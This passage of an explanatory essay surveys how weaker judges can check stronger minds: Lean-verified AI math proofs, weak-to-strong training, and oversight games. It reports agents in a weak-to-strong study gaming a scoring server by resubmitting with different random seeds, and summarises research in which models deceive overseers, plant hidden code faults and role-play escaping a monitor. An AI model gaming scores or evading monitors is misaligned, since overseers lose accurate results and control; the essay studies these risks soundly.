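These rules therefore suit conclusions that rest on a lot of independent evidence, but they don't help with a long mathematical proof in which every step has to be right. If the prover keeps halving a proof with a million steps, the guaranteed payoff is about one in two million, and checking every step would take less work. A prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose, because the judge can't tell that argument from a false one.

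The theorem also assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly, but even experts can miss mistakes. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three co-authors found and corrected the error.

### Hundreds of proofs from one model

Mathematicians don't have to judge each step of a proof themselves if it is written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

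A mathematician who could never have found one of these proofs can run the checker and be almost certain that the formal theorem follows from its assumptions. She still has to confirm that this is the theorem the manuscript describes, since a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. Comparing the two statements takes expertise, but usually much less time than finding the proof.

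The manuscripts without Lean proofs need human reviewers, and OpenAI says that some could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. These corrections don't show how many errors remain, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had said that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review" for ten other research problems.

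A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. If people gave the model hints or chose the best of a thousand attempts, the proof would still be valid, but the model would be less capable at mathematics than it seems. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

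### Training a model that knows more than its teacher

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, but a supervisor can still try to train a stronger model using judgments that are sometimes wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalisation that imitates this situation. A weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a strong model on those labels. The strong model might copy the mistakes, or it might use its own knowledge to do better than the weak model.

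Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has closed half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites later work that applies weak-to-strong generalization to vision models and combines it with debate.

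In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of it within five days.

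The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks or models. The best one also succeeded on tests of mathematics and programming, but another succeeded only on mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The experiment also gave the agents feedback that a real supervisor of a stronger mind would lack, because it required somebody to know the right answers. The agents couldn't see the correct labels for the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate a score. Some agents exploited this by repeating a method with different random settings and keeping the best result.

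### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Another way to study weak supervisors is to make them compete with stronger models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other: a social deduction game, a debate before a judge, a search for deliberately hidden faults in code, and a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape its monitor.

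They gave each model separate Elo scores, like those of chess players, for overseeing and for evading oversight. If the overseer has score G and its opponent has score H, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same score as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then estimated how these scores depend on a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

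Oversight can also be done in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and so on. Smaller gaps in ability make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each have an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51 percent.

The table gives their estimates for a model 400 points above its first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages for each game.

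| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Social deduction | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7 percent, but that is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, though debate levels off near 50 percent.

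More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading judges. In the coding game, stronger models produced more hidden faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to detect.

These figures are extrapolated from fairly simple games, and the models deceived only because the researchers told them to. A real system might behave differently. The estimates also treat the stages as independent, although a mistake at one stage could make the next more likely to fail.

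The two models may also be incomparable. An overseer 400 points behind the stronger model could still be a useful check on it if the overseer is better at noticing a particular kind of mistake.

### Is there an inherent limit?

*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that to judge how intelligent a system is, an evaluator must share enough of the system's senses and ways of interpreting what it senses. As the two diverge, it claims, the evaluator's judgments become less accurate, until the evaluator can no longer reliably tell how intelligent the system is. The preprint concludes that our ability to evaluate increasingly autonomous AI systems is inherently limited.

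*On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) says that the less we know about a subject, the harder it is to evaluate, and that we usually underestimate its intelligence as a result, as people long did with animals. For example, someone who had never heard of echolocation could easily miss a bat's most impressive ability.

But the preprint's argument is about efficient evaluation. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), an earlier preprint with a similar thesis, also not peer reviewed, examines whether one can judge a system without independently sampling its whole environment and its responses. An evaluator who could do all that sampling would escape the limit. This is often impossible in practice, because a system with just 100 yes-or-no inputs can face about 10^30 different situations. The problem is therefore serious even if it isn't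 inherent.

Colin's test shows that an evaluator can sometimes judge an ability without sharing the senses behind it. He uses 20 coin tosses to establish that Dana can tell the balls apart, although he can't see the difference and doesn't know how she does it. Similarly, someone can verify a Lean proof without sharing any of the ideas that led to it. So judging what another mind can do doesn't always require a similar mind.

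However, Colin knew what to test only because Dana told him that the balls differed. If she had kept quiet, he might never have discovered that she could see a difference he couldn't. Confirming that a mind has a particular ability is much easier than showing that it has no others, and the second task gets harder as minds become less alike. This narrower claim seems right, and it applies whether or not the evaluator is the weaker of the two.

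In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argue that claims about a system's intelligence are meaningful only if we take the evaluator into account. That is a good reason to say who tested a system and how. But a system can have an ability before anyone knows how to test for it, just as Dana could tell the balls apart before Colin thought of a way to test her.

B can sometimes find out that A ranks above it in the inferential ordering. If they agree on a list of questions, B can check that A makes every inference that B can make on those questions, and at least one more that B can verify but couldn't have found. B will find it harder to compare two minds that both rank above it, because they may differ only on questions that B hasn't thought of or whose answers it can't check.

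*How to measure intelligence beyond human scale* proposes a contest in which two minds set each other questions. Such a contest could reveal some of those differences, but if the two minds gave different answers, B would still need a proof, an experiment or a test like Colin's to find out which was right.
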